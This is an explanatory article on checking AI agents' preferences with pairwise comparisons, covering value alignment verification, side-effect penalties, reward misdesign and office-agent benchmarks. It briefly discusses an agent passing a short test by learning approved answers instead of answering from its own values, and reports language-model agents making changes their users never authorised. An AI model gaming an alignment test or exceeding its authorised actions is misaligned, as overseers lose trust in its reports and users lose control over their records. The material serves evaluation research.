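A test with one question for every inequality would be very long. A grid with 100 cells and four actions per cell has up to 300 inequalities, even with only one best action per cell. Most are redundant because the others already imply them. To check whether a question is redundant, a computer can search for weights that give the right answer to every other question and the wrong answer to this one. If no such weights exist, the question can be removed.

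This is a job for linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under constraints that are themselves weighted sums. If xᵢ is the difference in feature counts for question i, the program is

minimise xᵢ · w, subject to xⱼ · w ≥ 0 for every other question j, and xᵢ · w ≥ −1.

A minimum of 0 means that the other answers already determine the answer to question i, so the question can be removed. Otherwise the minimum is −1, the lower bound set by the last constraint, and the question must be kept. The computer must remove questions one at a time, because two identical questions make each other redundant and removing both would lose the information they share.

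The parcel robot's four trajectories make six pairs. The owner ranks them, from best to worst, as A (corridor), B (short way), C (stays put) and D (breaks the vase and never arrives). Preferring A to B means −v > 0, and so does preferring C to D, so only one of these comparisons is needed. Preferring B to C means d + v > 0. Adding −v > 0 to this gives d > 0, which is what preferring A to C or B to D would establish. Adding −v > 0 again gives d − v > 0, which means preferring A to D. The test therefore needs only two of the six comparisons, A against B and B against C, and each corresponds to one face of the wedge.

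### Two questions for an island

One of the two questions for Brown and colleagues' island world compares moving to the goal with visiting more path cells. The other compares path cells with water.

The simplest pairs of this kind are easy to write down. In the first, the robot is next to the goal. One trajectory steps onto it at once, and the other spends one more turn on the path and then steps onto it. Their returns are goal and path + γ × goal, where each name stands for the agent's weight on that feature and γ is the discount factor. In the second pair, two routes of the same length differ in a single cell, which is path in one and water in the other. The agent gives the person's answers if

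(1 − γ) × goal − path > 0

path − water > 0

The next table applies these inequalities with γ set at 0.95.

| Weights | Goal | Path | Water | First inequality | Second inequality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 50 | −1 | −50 | 3.5 | 49 | – |
| Agent 1 | 20 | −2 | −10 | 3 | 8 | Passes |
| Agent 2 | 50 | 3 | −50 | −0.5 | 53 | Fails |
| Agent 3 | 50 | −1 | 0 | 3.5 | −1 | Fails |

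None of Agent 1's numbers match the person's, but it behaves as the person wants. Agent 2 has two of the numbers exactly right but would never finish the task. It gets 3 for every turn on the path, so with this discount factor an endless walk is worth 60, more than the 50 it would get for reaching the goal. Agent 3 would finish the task but prefers swimming to walking.

These two questions are enough on a map where, from every cell, some shortest route to the goal keeps to the path from its first step. An agent that passes both wants to arrive soon and prefers path to water, and on such a map these preferences never conflict. But suppose the coastline has a bay, which the robot can either walk around over five path cells or cross through one water cell. An agent with weights of 10 for the goal, −1 for path and −1.5 for water passes both questions but would swim across the bay, which the person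 would never do. For this map, the tester needs a third question comparing the two routes.

So the certificate applies only to the map the tester built it for. Brown and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, one short test can cover an infinite set of environments.

### When the person can't write down their weights

Everything so far relies on a person who can state their weights, because the tester uses those weights to work out which actions are best. Pairwise comparison is most useful for people who can't state their weights. Brown and colleagues suggest a way to build a test from such a person's answers.

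The tester first asks the person to compare pairs of trajectories and uses the answers to estimate the person's weights. Each answered comparison also becomes a candidate question for the agent. The tester then removes duplicates, drops questions whose trajectories differ in estimated value by less than ε, and uses linear programming to remove any that the rest make redundant.

In the parcel robot example, suppose the estimated weights are correct, at 10 and −4, and the tester sets ε at 3. Trajectory E breaks two vases and reaches the door, for a return of 2. The owner prefers E to C, which makes no delivery, but the two are close, and this time the owner mistakenly picks C.

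| Owner's answer | Inequality | Estimated gap | What happens to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | −v > 0 | 4 | Kept |
| C over D | −v > 0 | 4 | Removed as a duplicate |
| B over C | d + v > 0 | 6 | Kept |
| C over E (a mistake) | −d − 2v > 0 | 2 | Dropped, because the gap is below 3 |
| A over D | d − v > 0 | 14 | Removed as redundant |

The result is the same two-question test that the tester would have built from the owner's true weights.

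If the close call had stayed in the test with its mistaken answer, an agent with a door weight of 10 would need a vase weight below −5 to pass. The robot with a vase weight of −9 would meet that condition, while an exact copy of the owner, at −4, would fail. A test that requires a perfect score has no protection against a single wrong answer in the key. If a person gets 5% of comparisons wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in 50 answers is 92%. Mistakes are most common when options are close in value, so dropping close calls removes many of them.

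The filter would have been useful even if the owner had answered correctly. Preferring E to C means d + 2v > 0, which a robot with a vase weight of −9 doesn't satisfy, so it fails because of how it ranks two poor outcomes. It would have to choose between them only if the corridor and the one-vase route were both closed. If that can't happen in the building, this preference never affects the robot's behaviour, and including the question makes the test stricter, because it then tests the whole ranking and not just behaviour.

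Tests built from elicited answers are prone to failing aligned agents. When the tester knows the person's weights, each inequality compares a best action with a worse one. Otherwise, the pairs come from whatever recordings the tester has, and in many of them neither trajectory is close to the best available. Every such pair can exclude aligned agents from the passing region, though it doesn't let more misaligned agents pass.

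False passes come from gaps in the questions. If none of the recordings shows a blocked corridor or an equivalent, the robot that refuses to break a vase for a delivery may pass. The filter can also create gaps. Suppose the person values three outcomes at 5, 2.5 and 0. With ε at 3, the tester drops the questions comparing the first with the second and the second with the third. Unless the tester happens to compare the first with the third, an agent that ranks all three backwards can pass and then lose 5, well above the tolerance. The procedure is a sensible heuristic, but the proof for the polytope doesn't apply to it.

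### How well the procedure worked

Brown and colleagues tried this approach in a driving simulator, where position and speed vary continuously, so nobody can list the states and compute an inequality for each one. They built tests from 10 to 100 answers given by a simulated person. The tests became more accurate as the number of answers rose to about 50, and improved little after that. One test classified every agent correctly with only six questions.

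That six-question test is the most encouraging result in the experiment, but it was the best case, not a typical one. It shows that a short test can work in a world much less tidy than a grid. A tester who had just built a six-question test couldn't tell whether it was a good one, because checking that requires the weights that the person can't supply.

The researchers also ran a small pilot using their own preferences instead of simulated ones. Accuracy peaked at 72%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The pilot is weak evidence of how well the test would work for people who didn't design it and don't know what the features are.

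The 72% figure has a more basic problem. To grade the tests, the authors needed to know which agents were really aligned, but they had no list of true weights for human preferences. Instead, they inspected one trajectory for each reward function and judged whether it was aligned, a procedure they call unjustified. One trajectory shows what an agent does from one starting point. The robot with a vase weight of −12 looks aligned on any day when the corridor is open. If the authors inspected a trajectory from such a day and the test failed the robot, the grading would count that correct verdict as an error. It could also count a wrong verdict as correct. The tests may therefore have been better or worse than 72%, and we can't tell which from the pilot.

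The results for grid worlds have firmer support. In *[Re] Value Alignment Verification*, Panigrahi and Patnaik (2022) rewrote the whole procedure from scratch, with some help from the original code, and found high accuracy and low rates of false passes and false failures. The methods also worked with a larger set of actions and with rewards that depend on the features in a non-linear way. Their study covers only grid worlds, so it doesn't bear on the driving simulator or the pilot.

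### What the certificate takes for granted

Brown and colleagues say their biggest assumption is that the person and the agent share the same features. They reply in part that features can be arbitrarily complex, which makes a weighted sum less restrictive than it sounds. For example, a person who minds a second broken vase more than the first can have a separate feature for "more than one vase broken". This is a good answer to the worry that values aren't linear, and Panigrahi and Patnaik's non-linear rewards also support it.

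The test can't detect whether an agent cares about something missing from the tester's list of features. For example, a parcel robot might have the same weights as its owner on the two listed features, doors and vases (10 and −4), but also get 3 for every lap of the lobby. The test has no question about laps, so the robot answers both questions correctly and then drives round the lobby for ever. The proof doesn't apply to this robot, but the tester can't tell that from the answers.

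Even a feature on the list can go untested if it always occurs together with another one. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns from recordings in which drivers stop for a pedestrian walking two dogs. The recordings never show a dog alone. Four reward functions fit them equally well: one ignores dogs, one rewards stopping for pedestrians with dogs, one rewards stopping for pedestrians or dogs, and one rewards stopping for every object, including leaves and plastic bags. The drivers had the third in mind, but a car that has learned the second may not stop for a stray dog. No comparison between the recordings can distinguish these two functions.

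Mahmud and colleagues conclude that value alignment verification can check an agent only in situations that occurred during training, and that it can detect misalignment but not correct it. The second limitation is by design, because the method only tests the agent. The first applies to tests built from recordings, but less so to the original theory. If a tester has written down their weights and their model of the road includes a stray dog, they will get an inequality for that case even if no one has filmed it. The tester still has to think of the stray dog in advance or include it in the model some other way.

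In their alternative, the agent still learns its reward from ranked trajectories, but the tester checks it by asking the agent to explain the reward it gives to particular situations, rather than to rank anything. A follow-up, *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (2024), shows what an explanation might look like for the car facing a pedestrian with dogs. It lists how much each feature contributes to the reward: 0.25 for the pedestrian, 0.15 for the dogs, 0.5 for the two together and 0.1 for other objects. The low figure for dogs suggests that the car may not take enough care around stray dogs, and the tester learns this from a scene already in the recordings. If the tester rejects the explanation, the agent offers another from a different reward function that fits the same data. The tester picks the better of the two, and the agent updates its reward.

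Mahmud and colleagues tried this in five small test worlds, where the dangerous areas and starting positions differed from those in training. The rewards learned with explanations predicted rankings in new situations better than rewards learned from comparisons alone, and in most of the worlds the agents avoided the dangerous areas better.

For a simple weighted sum, though, this is close to something Brown and colleagues already allow. A feature's contribution, measured as how fast the reward changes when the feature changes, is its weight. An agent that explains these contributions exactly therefore reveals its weights, and a tester who has the weights doesn't need comparisons. The added benefit of explanations is that a person can notice an odd weight without first working out what situation would expose it. But the person still has to recognise a wrong weight on sight, and the explanation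 has to include the feature that matters.

The proof also assumes that the agent is rational, meaning that it always finds and takes the best action by its own weights. This assumption is needed because the comparisons establish only how the agent ranks trajectories, not how it behaves. A robot could pass the test by ranking an intact vase above a broken one, and still hit the vase because it misjudges the width of its load. Brown and colleagues also develop tests that query the agent for actions, which come closer to measuring what the robot will do.

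Assuming that the agent is rational also rules out guessing. An agent that answers at random has no weights for the inequalities to describe, but it has a one-in-four chance of getting two questions right and a one-in-64 chance of getting six right. A tester who isn't sure that the agent has a stable ordering can repeat the questions in a different order, or test the same inequalities using new recordings with the same differences in feature counts. Either check makes the test longer than the two-question minimum, which applies only to agents that the tester already believes to be consistent.

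Finally, the agent has to answer truthfully, meaning that its answers come from the same reward function that drives its behaviour. This is easy to arrange for a robot whose software computes both from one set of weights. It is harder when one part of a system answers questions and another part acts, or when an agent has learned which answers people approve of. A short, fixed test is especially easy to pass by learning the approved answers, because there are so few of them. New recordings would catch an agent that had memorised the old ones, but not one that can work out what the person prefers and answer accordingly, whatever its own weights are.

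## How do comparisons settle trade-offs between a goal and its side effects?

The two-question test for the parcel robot shows that breaking a vase is bad and that a delivery is worth one broken vase, but not how many vases a delivery is worth. A robot with a door weight of 10 and a vase weight of −1 answers both questions as its owner would, but in a building with more vases it would break up to nine to deliver one parcel. The owner, whose vase weight is −4, would rather lose the delivery than break three.

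Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, put this trade-off into a single number. In simplified form, their agent's objective is

score = task reward − β × damage,

where damage measures the agent's effect on its surroundings. The exchange rate β is how much task reward the agent will give up to avoid one more unit of damage. (The Bradley–Terry formula uses the same letter for a chooser's reliability, but here β always means the price of damage.) The parcel robot's owner has a β of 4 when a delivery is worth 10.

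### Finding the price

Let G be the value of reaching the goal once, let damage be the number of broken objects, and let doing nothing score 0. Suppose a different owner, more careful than the first, answers two questions. They would rather the robot did nothing than reach the goal with two objects broken. They would also rather it reached the goal with one object broken than did nothing. These answers mean that

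0 > G − 2β, so β > G/2

G − β > 0, so β < G

For this owner, the harm of one broken object therefore outweighs half the value of achieving a goal, but not the full value. The next table shows how three agents score the same options. A positive score means the agent prefers the option to doing nothing.

| Agent's β | One goal, one broken | One goal, two broken | Two goals, three broken | Result on the two questions |
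|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3G | 0.7G | 0.4G | 1.1G | Fails |
| 0.55G | 0.45G | −0.1G | 0.35G | Passes |
| 0.9G | 0.1G | −0.8G | −0.7G | Passes |

The agent at 0.3G fails because it would break two objects to reach one goal. The other two pass, but they differ on whether to break three objects to reach two goals. On the island map, an agent could pass with the wrong numbers and still behave well. Here, different numbers lead to different behavior, and the owner's two answers don't show which agent is right.

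The tester can ask the owner to choose between doing nothing and reaching two goals while breaking three objects, a choice on which the two agents disagree. The second option is worth 2G − 3β, which is positive if β is below two thirds of G. If the owner prefers it to doing nothing, their β lies between 0.5G and 0.67G, and the agent with β = 0.9G fails. If they prefer doing nothing, their β lies between 0.67G and G, and the agent with β = 0.55G fails.

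More generally, comparing m goals and n broken objects with doing nothing shows whether β is above or below (m/n)G. To halve the original range, the tester asks about three goals and four broken objects, which tests 0.75G. The next question uses eight broken objects and tests 0.625G or 0.875G, depending on the first answer. Each answer halves the range again, but the questions soon become hard to answer. The fourth involves 32 broken objects, and few people have a view on whether 19 deliveries would justify breaking that many.

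To keep the numbers small, the tester can use a gamble and ask whether the owner would accept breaking one object for certain in return for a 75% chance of reaching the goal. This trade is worth 0.75G − β, so it tests the same threshold as breaking four objects to reach three goals. As with any lottery question, the result depends on the owner weighing chances by expected value.

The answers also become less reliable as the range narrows, because the options get closer in value. Suppose the owner's true penalty for each broken object is 0.7G. The options in the two opening questions differ by 0.3G and 0.4G, but achieving two goals while breaking three objects differs from doing nothing by only 0.1G. If the owner answers that question wrong, strict halving discards the part of the range that contains the true penalty. Reweighting a list of candidate penalties, as in the parcel robot example,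 avoids this.

The tester can stop once the remaining candidates would all make the same choices in the agent's actual work. For example, the two agents that passed will behave alike if the robot never has to choose between doing nothing and a job that achieves between 0.55 and 0.9 goals for each object it breaks.

Some answers don't fit any value of β. Under the formula, ten goals with ten objects broken is worth ten times as much as one goal with one broken, so an owner who accepts one broken object for one goal should also accept ten for ten. If they refuse, the tenth broken object may matter more to them than the first, and the tester then needs a different way of counting damage.

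### The price of a crash

Designers often decide for themselves how much of a side effect to accept in pursuit of a goal, and comparisons can show what they have chosen. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (2023), Knox, Allievi and colleagues surveyed 19 publications on training self-driving cars with reward functions. They examined ten of these functions closely and could apply the following test to nine.

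Knox and colleagues compared two trajectories, one in which a car drives successfully until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. They presume that any appropriate set of stakeholders would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions ranked the crash higher.

A reward for progress can easily rank crashing above staying parked. Suppose a function gives 1 point for each metre travelled and subtracts 100 for a collision. A car that crashes halfway through a one-kilometre trip scores 400 points, while a parked car scores 0.

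Ranking the parked car above the crash isn't enough, because the penalty for crashing may still be far too low. Knox and colleagues therefore add a successful trip and look for the indifference point, the chance of success p at which setting out is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

value of parking = p × value of success + (1 − p) × value of crashing.

Suppose parking is worth 0, a successful 10-kilometre trip is worth 100, and a trip that ends in a crash halfway is worth −900. Driving and parking are equally good when the probability of a successful trip, p, is 0.9, or nine successful trips for every crash. Nine full trips and one half trip make 95 kilometres, so driving scores higher than parking under this reward function as long as the car crashes less than once every 95 kilometres. If the designer wanted at least 100,000 kilometres between crashes, the crash would have to be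 worth about −1,000,000.

Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would allow a car to crash about 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. Seven ranked the crash above parking, so they would allow any crash rate. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.

The teenage driver is a loose standard, chosen because American law forbids drunk driving but allows 16-year-olds to drive. These numbers are unacceptable even by a very loose standard.

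A car that is still learning crashes a lot, so with a realistic crash penalty it may correctly learn to stay parked, and then it never improves. A designer might defend a low penalty for this reason. Knox and colleagues reply that how bad a crash is doesn't depend on how well the car currently drives. They suggest starting training with a small penalty and raising it to the true value as the car improves, but someone still has to decide what the true value is. Eight of the publications describe how their rewards were designed, and in all eight cases the designers adjusted them by trial and error until the car learned to drive acceptably. Weights chosen this way may show what helped one program learn, but they don't show how bad anyone thinks a crash is.

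### One penalty for every kind of damage

A car designer can list crashes as something to avoid, but Krakovna and colleagues wanted a penalty for side effects that would work without such a list. They used two examples to show why a large enough benefit should be able to outweigh the penalty. In the first, an agent has to get somewhere quickly, and there is a vase on the shortest path. In the second, it has to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A rule against irreversible changes would save the vase but forbid the omelette, however much someone wanted it.

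With a penalty of β points per unit of damage, the agent can make the right choice in both cases. Suppose walking round the vase loses the agent 2 points, making the omelette earns 50 points and requires breaking three eggs, and each broken thing counts as one unit of damage. The agent will walk round the vase if β is above 2 and make the omelette if 3β is below 50, so any β between 2 and about 16.7 works.

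Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 for β, the weight on the side-effect penalty. They kept the value that scored best on a performance measure that represented the designer's true preferences and was hidden from the agent. This is a reasonable way to compare penalties in a small test world, but it requires the researchers to have written down what they want. A person who can't do that would have to choose β by comparing runs.

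In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) trained agents with different penalties for side effects and found that no single penalty strength was clearly the best. The agents act on a grid that follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, where cells live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. They earn points by building patterns in marked places or removing red ones. Destroying the fragile green patterns nearby doesn't affect the points, and the researchers measured how much of these patterns the agents destroyed. The penalty applied to each cell that changed from its starting state. These are the averages for removal tasks on levels without random growth, with the task score and the damage each scaled to a maximum of 1.

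| Penalty in training | Task score | Damage to green patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 2.0 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

Wainwright and Eckersley thought that a penalty of 1.0 gave a good trade-off on these levels. Whether it does depends on how much weight a person gives to damage, which is separate from the penalty used in training. If β is that weight and a run's value is its task score minus β times its damage, then at a β of 1, destroying all the green patterns would cancel out a perfect task score. The agent trained with no penalty is best for someone whose β is below 0.75, the agent trained at 1.0 is best between 0.75 and about 1.9, and the agent trained at 2.0 is best above that.

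By the same calculation, the penalty of 1.0 is better on their building tasks for anyone whose β is between 0.5 and about 1.9. So their choice suits a fairly wide range of people, although results varied a lot between levels and these boundaries are approximate. To find out whether it suits a particular person, a tester could show them typical runs from the agents trained at 1.0 and 2.0 and ask which is better.

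### Why the measure of damage has to come first

Changing β changes how much the damage score counts, but not which of two outcomes gets the higher score, so no value of β can correct a measure that ranks their damage in the wrong order.

One measure that Krakovna and colleagues tested depends only on whether the agent could still return to the state it is being compared with. Any irreversible change gets the maximum score of 1, so breaking a hundred vases counts the same as breaking one. This measure can't satisfy both of the careful owner's answers, because accepting one broken object for a goal requires G − β > 0, while refusing two now requires G − β < 0.

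The researchers saw the same problem in a test where the agent has to push a box out of its way. The shortest route leaves the box stuck in a corner, while a slightly longer one leaves it where the agent can still move it. Neither push can be undone exactly, so both get the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the shorter route. Trying all eight values of β didn't help. The agents did choose the longer route under a measure called relative reachability, which averages how much harder it has become to reach each possible state of the world.

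A damage measure also needs a baseline, a state to compare the result with. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent may try to stop changes it did not cause. In another of the group's tests, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Relative reachability with this baseline led the agent to take the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi would be an irreversible change from the starting state.

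In Wainwright and Eckersley's experiments, penalizing agents for changing the grid from its starting state increased damage to yellow patterns that grow at random. On removal tasks, agents trained without a penalty scored 0.09 for damage to these patterns, about what randomness alone would produce. With a penalty of 0.5, the damage score was 0.91, because the agents destroyed new growth to bring the grid closer to its starting state. Doubling the penalty only lowered the damage score to 0.87, and it cut the task score from 0.70 to 0.29. The researchers had not expected such a simple penalty to do well on levels that change on their own.

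A general penalty can also block a change that the person wants. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, tested a robot in a room with a toy train that stops unless someone gives it a new battery. The person wants the train to keep running and the robot to stand by a purple door. Both general penalties in the test treated battery use as damage.

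In the easy version, the robot gets a reward for both standing by the door and keeping the train running, and it changes the battery as long as the penalty is small. The penalties never solved the hard version, in which the designer rewarded only standing by the door. Keeping the train running then earns nothing, so any β above 0 makes the robot leave the battery alone, and a β of 0 gives it no reason to fetch one.

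Shah and colleagues solved both versions by having the robot draw conclusions from the state of the room when it arrived. One battery was already gone and the train was running, which suggested that someone had wanted it to run. But this method can miss damage that the person never had reason to risk. In another room, the vase was far from the person's usual route, so the robot learned almost nothing about its value and broke it.

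Pairwise comparisons can reveal a bad measure of side effects if the tester chooses pairs in which the task goes equally well. If a person strongly prefers one broken vase to a hundred but the measure scores them the same, the measure is missing something. If a person prefers the outcome with the higher damage score, such as a customer eating the sushi rather than a robot taking it away, the measure ranks the two outcomes in the wrong order. Neither answer fits any positive β, the weight given to side effects, so it makes sense to ask these questions before trying to set β.

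The tester can repair the side-effect measure by splitting it into separate features and learning a weight for each. Krakovna and colleagues suggested using human feedback to learn how much it matters to keep different states reachable. They doubted that feedback alone would teach an agent to avoid side effects in general, because that depends on how varied the examples are and how well the agent generalizes from them. Feedback is also limited to the damage that people notice.

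### Pricing effort in a language-model agent

Many newer agents are language models that send messages, make bookings and edit records. Their mistakes cause less physical damage, but a person may still prefer one successful run to another.

In *RideWay*, Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) used human comparisons to decide how heavily to penalize two kinds of unnecessary effort in agents that book rides through conversations in Chinese: extra turns (messages to the user) and extra tool calls (such as address searches). For each task, people acting as support agents set a reference number of turns and calls, and only effort above that reference counts against the agent.

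Annotators read two successful runs of the same task and said which was more efficient, without seeing how many turns or tool calls each run used or which model had produced it. Han and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to 320 of these judgements. An extra turn counted against a run about twice as much as an extra tool call (90% interval 1.4 to 3.0). In the resulting score, each extra tool call multiplies a run's value by 0.88 and each extra turn by 0.78.

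The score predicted 79% of clear preferences on tasks that the researchers hadn't used to fit it. It was right on 91% of pairs in which the number of extra turns differed. When only the number of tool calls differed, it was right half the time, no better than chance. In those pairs, the annotators had preferred the run with more calls exactly as often as the run with fewer.

Despite this result, people do seem to care about tool calls. A second annotator judged 23 of the pairs that differed only in tool calls and agreed with the first on 78% of them, so both were responding to something in the runs that the count doesn't capture. Some extra calls are repeated searches for the wrong place, while others check that the booking meets the user's needs. The measure needs to distinguish useful calls from wasteful ones before the weight given to a call can be very informative.

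The weight given to each side effect may also differ for other people and places. One person supplied most of the labels, and Han and colleagues warn that customers elsewhere may feel differently about being asked questions.

*RideWay* gives every failed run a score of 0 and every successful run a score above 0, so no amount of saved effort can make up for failure. The researchers chose this rule in advance rather than deriving it from comparisons, and the annotators never compared a success with a failure.

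Developers can dictate the other trade-offs as well. Suppose two teams use a language model to judge pairs of runs. One tells its judge to put safety above completion, and the other tells its judge to favour the completed run in borderline cases. The judges, following their instructions, may choose differently between an agent that finished the task with one doubtful change and an agent that stopped to ask. An agent that agrees with either judge matches that team's instruction but may not match the users' preferences, which the developers could learn by asking the users.

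### Changes that nobody authorised

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) judges side effects by whether the user authorised them, instead of weighing them against the goal. Its benchmark, SABench, has 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task lists the changes the user has authorised, and a program checks the agent's log for any others, apart from minor bookkeeping such as marking a message as read. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's complaint. Four of the eleven models tested also added an unrequested comment to a related internal ticket.

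Of the runs that met the goal, 12.8% also contained an unauthorised change. This figure includes 45 deliberately ambiguous tasks on which the agent is supposed to ask a question before doing anything. These tasks have no goal to check, so every run on them counts as meeting the goal. On the other 156 tasks, the figure is 4.1%.

Models with similar success rates differed widely in how often they made unauthorised changes. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 each met the goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

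In another test, three models were told to stop and ask before sending anything outside the organisation or changing something the user hadn't named. The test used 115 tasks, most of them chosen from the riskier groups. The table gives the changes per 100 runs, with the last column calculated from the other two.

| Model | Fewer runs with unauthorised changes | Fewer goals met | Goals lost per violating run avoided |
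|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13.0 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 13.0 | 13.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 17.4 | 13.1 | 0.8 |

*Task Success Is Not Enough* sets a fixed boundary, but anyone deciding whether to use this instruction still has to judge how bad a violating run is compared with an unfinished task. A manager who considers them equally bad would use the instruction with Qwen 3.5 Plus but not with GPT-5.4, while one who considers a violating run twice as bad would use it with all three models.

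Failing to complete a goal may matter less than the benchmark results suggest. The benchmark doesn't simulate the rest of the conversation, so if a task has a clear request, a run that ends with a question counts as a failure. A real user could say yes and let the agent finish. The manager would then be comparing an unauthorised change with an interruption rather than a failed task.

The boundary is partly a matter of opinion. Three people who hadn't worked on the benchmark judged 106 possible changes and reached no clear majority on 28 of them. On the other 78, the majority agreed with the benchmark in 72 cases and was more permissive in the remaining six.

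### Is it a limit or a very high price?

A limit on side effects has a practical advantage over a penalty when the agent can always comply. An office agent that isn't sure whether it may send an email can ask, or leave the email unsent. A program can check the log for violations without deciding how harmful each change was. With a penalty, enough small gains will justify any violation. If the penalty for forwarding a confidential message equals the value of 50 tasks, the agent will forward it to finish 51.

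Limits work less well when every useful action carries some risk. A car designed to allow no chance of a crash could never drive, so its designer has to specify how much risk is acceptable, for example with an indifference point. Limits can also forbid things that people want, as in the omelette example.

A person who says an agent must never do something may mean a strict limit or just a very large penalty. The next table shows how the two differ when the penalty for one violation is 50G. It compares each option with doing nothing.

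| Option | Choice with a price of 50G | Choice with a strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 goals, one certain violation | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| 100 goals, one certain violation | Go ahead | Do nothing |
| 1 goal, 10% chance of a violation | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| 1 goal, 1% chance of a violation | Go ahead | Do nothing |

Only the second and fourth questions distinguish someone with a strict limit from someone who gives the side effect a large but finite weight. The tester has to make the reward large enough, or the risk small enough, for someone with a finite weight to accept. A person who accepts either option doesn't have a strict limit. If they refuse 100 goals, that shows only that they weigh the side effect at least 100 times as heavily as one goal. They might accept 1,000, so no finite number of refusals proves that a limit exists.

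A strict limit of this kind can't occur in standard utility theory, because the theory assumes what Knox and colleagues call continuity. If someone prefers a success to doing nothing, and doing nothing to a violation, then there is some chance of success at which they are indifferent between doing nothing and a gamble between the success and the violation. A person with a strict limit refuses the gamble however small the chance of a violation, so they have no such point and no finite β describes them.

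The tester may not need to settle the question completely for an agent. If the agent can complete at most 40 tasks in a run and counts a violation as a loss of 50G, it will never choose a guaranteed violation. But it will still accept up to a 2% risk of a violation to complete one task, and over thousands of runs those risks add up. A test that offers only guaranteed violations would not detect this.

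The ride-booking comparisons have the same problem. Besides their weighted score, Han and colleagues tried a strict rule that always ranks the run with fewer extra turns higher and uses tool calls only to break ties. It predicted 80.0% of preferences and the weighted score predicted 78.7%, a difference too small to show that either is better. To tell them apart, an annotator would have to compare a run with one extra turn to a run with, say, five extra tool calls. The weighted score ranks the first run higher, and the strict rule ranks the second higher. Many such comparisons would show whether people weigh extra turns against extra tool calls or always put fewer turns first.

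A tester can also offer two options that both break the rule. Suppose one run makes one unauthorised change and finishes no tasks, while another makes two and finishes 200. If each unauthorised change counts as a loss of 50G, where G is the value of one finished task, the second run is better, since 200G − 100G is more than −50G. Someone who always puts fewer violations first will choose the first run. A check that only marks runs as compliant or not will fail both and doesn't rank them, much as the reachability measure doesn't distinguish one broken vase from a hundred.

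To separate permission from damage, the tester can show two runs in which an agent deletes the same file, one with the user's approval and one without. If the person prefers the approved deletion, the record of each run has to include whether the user approved, because the files end up the same in both. A harder pair compares one unapproved deletion with three approved ones, with the task finished in both runs. A person who prefers the three approved deletions is judging by more than the number of files lost.

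## How many comparisons are needed?

A tester may have to question the person to learn their ordering and the agent to check whether its ordering matches. The person usually has to answer more questions. The six-question driving test, for instance, came from 100 answers by a simulated person. But the person has to answer these questions only once, and the tester can then give the same short test to any number of agents.

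The number also depends on what the tester wants to establish and what they can assume. Shorter tests generally rely on stronger assumptions.

### Ranking a list without structure

Suppose a person wants to rank 100 outcomes, and the tester knows nothing about what the outcomes have in common. There are 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 pairs, but if the person's preferences are transitive, some answers follow from others, so the tester doesn't have to ask about every pair.

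In the worst case, the tester still needs at least 525 comparisons. There are about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ ways to order 100 outcomes, and each answer can leave at least half of the remaining orders possible, so 524 answers may not be enough to single out one order. A simple method comes close to this minimum, never taking more than 573 comparisons. The tester builds a sorted list one outcome at a time, comparing each new outcome with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on.

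Checking an agent against the finished ranking of 100 items takes only 99 comparisons, one for each pair of neighbours in the list. If the agent is consistent and ranks every neighbouring pair correctly, it ranks all 4,950 pairs correctly. The tester needs all 99, because if one were skipped, an agent that swaps only the two neighbours in that pair would pass.

### Choosing questions when outcomes have features

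Fewer rankings are possible when a person's values depend on a few features. Suppose a person values 100 outcomes by a weighted sum of two features. For each pair of outcomes, the weights that value both equally form a line through the origin in the plane of weights. The 4,950 lines cut the plane into at most 9,900 wedges, and all the weights in a wedge give the same ranking. The tester can choose each pair so that its line splits the remaining wedges in half, and the answer then rules out one half. Fourteen questions are enough, compared with at least 525 when the outcomes could be ranked in any order.

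*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Kevin Jamieson and Robert Nowak, 2011) studies a related case. It places the outcomes in a space with a few dimensions, such as a robot's speed and its distance from the furniture, and assumes that the person prefers whichever outcome is closer to some ideal point. The average number of comparisons needed to rank n outcomes then grows roughly with d × log n, where d is the number of dimensions, whereas sorting an unstructured list takes about n × log n. The tester has to choose the pairs well to get this saving, because ranking the outcomes from randomly chosen pairs would take almost all of them.

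A tester who wants the weights themselves can use the same halving method. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, assume that the weights are never negative and add up to 1. With m features, the tester therefore has m − 1 directions to search. For each direction, they construct a pair of options that tests the middle of the remaining range, and keep the half that fits the answer. If the person makes no mistakes, the number of questions grows in proportion to

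m × log(√m / r),

where r is the largest acceptable distance between the estimated weights and the true ones.

With five features and r = 0.01, each of the four ranges starts no wider than 1.41 and has to shrink to 0.01. This takes at most eight exact halvings per range, or 32 questions in total. Ge and colleagues' proof allows the constructed pair to split the range slightly off-center, so an answer might remove only two fifths of the range, which would raise the total to 40. With exact halvings, making the estimate ten times more precise adds only 12 questions.

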